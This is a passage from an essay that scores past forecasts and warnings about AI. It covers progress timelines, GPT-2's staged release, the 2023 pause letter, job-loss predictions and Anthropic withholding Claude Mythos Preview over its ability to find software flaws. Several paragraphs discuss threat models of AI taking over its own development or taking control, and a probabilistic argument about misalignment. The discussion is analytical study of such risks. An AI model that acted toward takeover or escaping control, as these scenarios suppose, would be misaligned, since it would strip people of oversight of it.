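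Later forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave even odds that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of experts still gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving one by 2040. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*).

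The 2026 panel was similarly surprised. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 percent of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

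People who expect a catastrophe have made the opposite mistake of overestimating the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by their own measures AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to 75 percent in July. They were grading their own work and had some room to be generous, but they still reported that progress was slower than they had predicted.

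Their expected dates have moved both later and earlier. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over its own development in 2027. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected AI to replace software engineers only in late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it likely that in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows down much. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

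Revising a forecast in both directions is a good sign, because forecasters who always revise in the same direction should have anticipated the change. But the November revision relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, and on its guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derive that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR would not be surprised if total progress were only 1.3 times the old rate, in which case the same reasoning would put AI's speedup at only about 1.2 times.

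Others have also moved their dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, sees a risk that AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. It also records many skeptics. The forecast about AI researchers will be easy to check at the end of 2027 by seeing whether companies still need people to do research. Christiano's warning will be harder to check, because most people who see a modest risk would also expect a year to pass without a takeover.

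### What accuracy about abilities implies about catastrophe

For now, a good record of predicting things like AI's test scores gives us little reason to prefer someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A correlation could still appear, because only 38 of 172 questions had been settled and many had nothing to do with AI.

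The argument about misalignment has four premises, and AI's recent progress mainly supports the first, that AI will surpass people at the tasks that confer power. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance would put the chance that all four are true at 41 percent. Becoming certain of the first would raise that only to 51 percent, because the other three would be as doubtful as before.

The record shows that AI did not need decades to do advanced mathematics or find serious security flaws, which removes one common reason for calm. It does much less to weaken the view that AI will become powerful but people will control it.

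### Scoring a warning that people heeded

Warnings are harder to score than forecasts because people may act on them and prevent the harm. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might misread the new year's date. Very little went wrong, and many people decided the warnings had been hype. Looking at places that took fewer precautions is a better check. Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and also had few problems. This suggests some of the money was wasted, although both countries benefited from software that others had repaired.

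The same check works for some warnings about AI. A precaution that nobody took, or that soon stopped working, can't explain why the harm did not occur.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and published only a small version of it. The company said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. Headline writers called the full model too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and of preventing other scientists from checking its work.

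OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay can explain the lack of misuse only for a short time, because two graduate students at Brown University built a similar model and put it online that August. Anyone could download the original after November, and no wave of harm followed.

The critics were right about GPT-2, which was too weak to do much damage. OpenAI was less wrong than the headlines, because it had described a possible danger and called its decision an experiment. Spammers and fraudsters took up language models once better ones appeared, so OpenAI had identified some real kinds of misuse several years early.

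### The pause letter

The March 2023 letter asked whether we should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all the jobs and risk losing control of civilization. It did not predict that any of this would happen by a particular date. Gebru and her co-authors said the letter ignored present harms. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent AI researchers, argued publicly against the letter's proposed six-month pause.

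No leading laboratory joined the pause, so it can't explain why civilization is still here. Developers have spent more than three and a half years training far more powerful systems without a catastrophe. That counts against anyone who thought catastrophe was imminent, but how much depends on the risk they expected. If AI development carried a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through this period safely would be about 68 percent. Someone who had considered that level of risk and no risk equally likely would now favor no risk by about 60 to 40. If the risk were 1 percent a year, survival would be almost as likely as with no risk at all, so the years without a catastrophe are little evidence against it.

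Other precautions also make the letter's warning harder to judge. Developers have tested and restricted their models since 2023, partly because people were worried, and those measures may have prevented some harm. The letter was right that systems would rapidly become competitive with people at general tasks, but what it said about harm was too vague to count as right or wrong.

### Mass job loss

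Predictions of job loss have a longer record. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines could do, though many readers took the figure as a forecast of unemployment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists were still in demand ten years later, and Hinton has admitted he was wrong about the timing.

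Hospitals kept training radiologists, so no precaution prevented a test of Hinton's prediction. If they had followed his advice to stop, patients would now face a shortage of radiologists. False alarms can also do harm, particularly when the recommended response is drastic.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. US unemployment is still below 5 percent, but Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, and economists at Stanford found in 2025 that employment among the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations had already fallen relative to other jobs. His prediction could still come true, although that would take an enormous change. Governments have done little to protect these jobs, so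 if the losses never arrive, it will be hard for him to argue that precautions prevented them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it had discovered thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Amodei had led research at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2, and skeptics saw the decision on Mythos as the same publicity trick.

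AISLE, a critic that sells AI security tools, gave small open models the code containing several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and many of the models identified the problem. That weakens the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws, but AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and finding those few lines among millions is a large part of the work. The UK AI Security Institute's tests soon confirmed that Mythos could carry out attacks no earlier model had completed, so those who dismissed its abilities as advertising were wrong.

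It is much harder to say whether a public release would have caused serious harm. Few people could use the model, so the lack of a known disaster involving it is almost no evidence either way. Unlike GPT-2, it came with a precaution that could have worked, because companies had time to repair their software. The precaution may also have been unnecessary, and we can't test what would have happened without it in the spring of 2026.

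Open models may provide a partial test of the warning. If they trail the best closed models by no more than they did in 2025, anyone will be able to download a model as good as Mythos Preview by about February 2027. If attacks then remain rare even against unpatched software, the warning will look exaggerated.

In the survey that closed on June 10, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it was closer to one than most of the panel had expected to see so soon.

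### Counting the misses

| Case | Misses by those who warned | Misses by those who dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Misuse of that model | None |
| Pause letter | None that anyone can score | None that anyone can score |
| Job loss | Hinton on radiologists | None so far |
| Mythos Preview | Unknown | Calling its abilities hype |

In these four cases, the people who warned have two clear misses and the people who dismissed them have one. The count changes when forecasts of AI's abilities are included. Steven Pinker was wrong about AI's ability to do simple counting and make a basic inference about time. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but ordinary chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. The superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI results in the tournament. On the other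 side, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

The totals depend on which cases one picks, so they can't show which camp is more reliable. The kinds of mistake are more informative. People who warned were mostly wrong about harm, which came later than they expected or not at all, while those who dismissed the warnings mostly misjudged what AI would be able to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption partly explains this. It also gives reason to doubt claims that a new ability will transform employment within a year or two, even if the ability is real. Some kinds of misuse are slow too, since convincing lies written by a model still have to reach people who will believe them, but someone with a working hacking tool can do damage at once.
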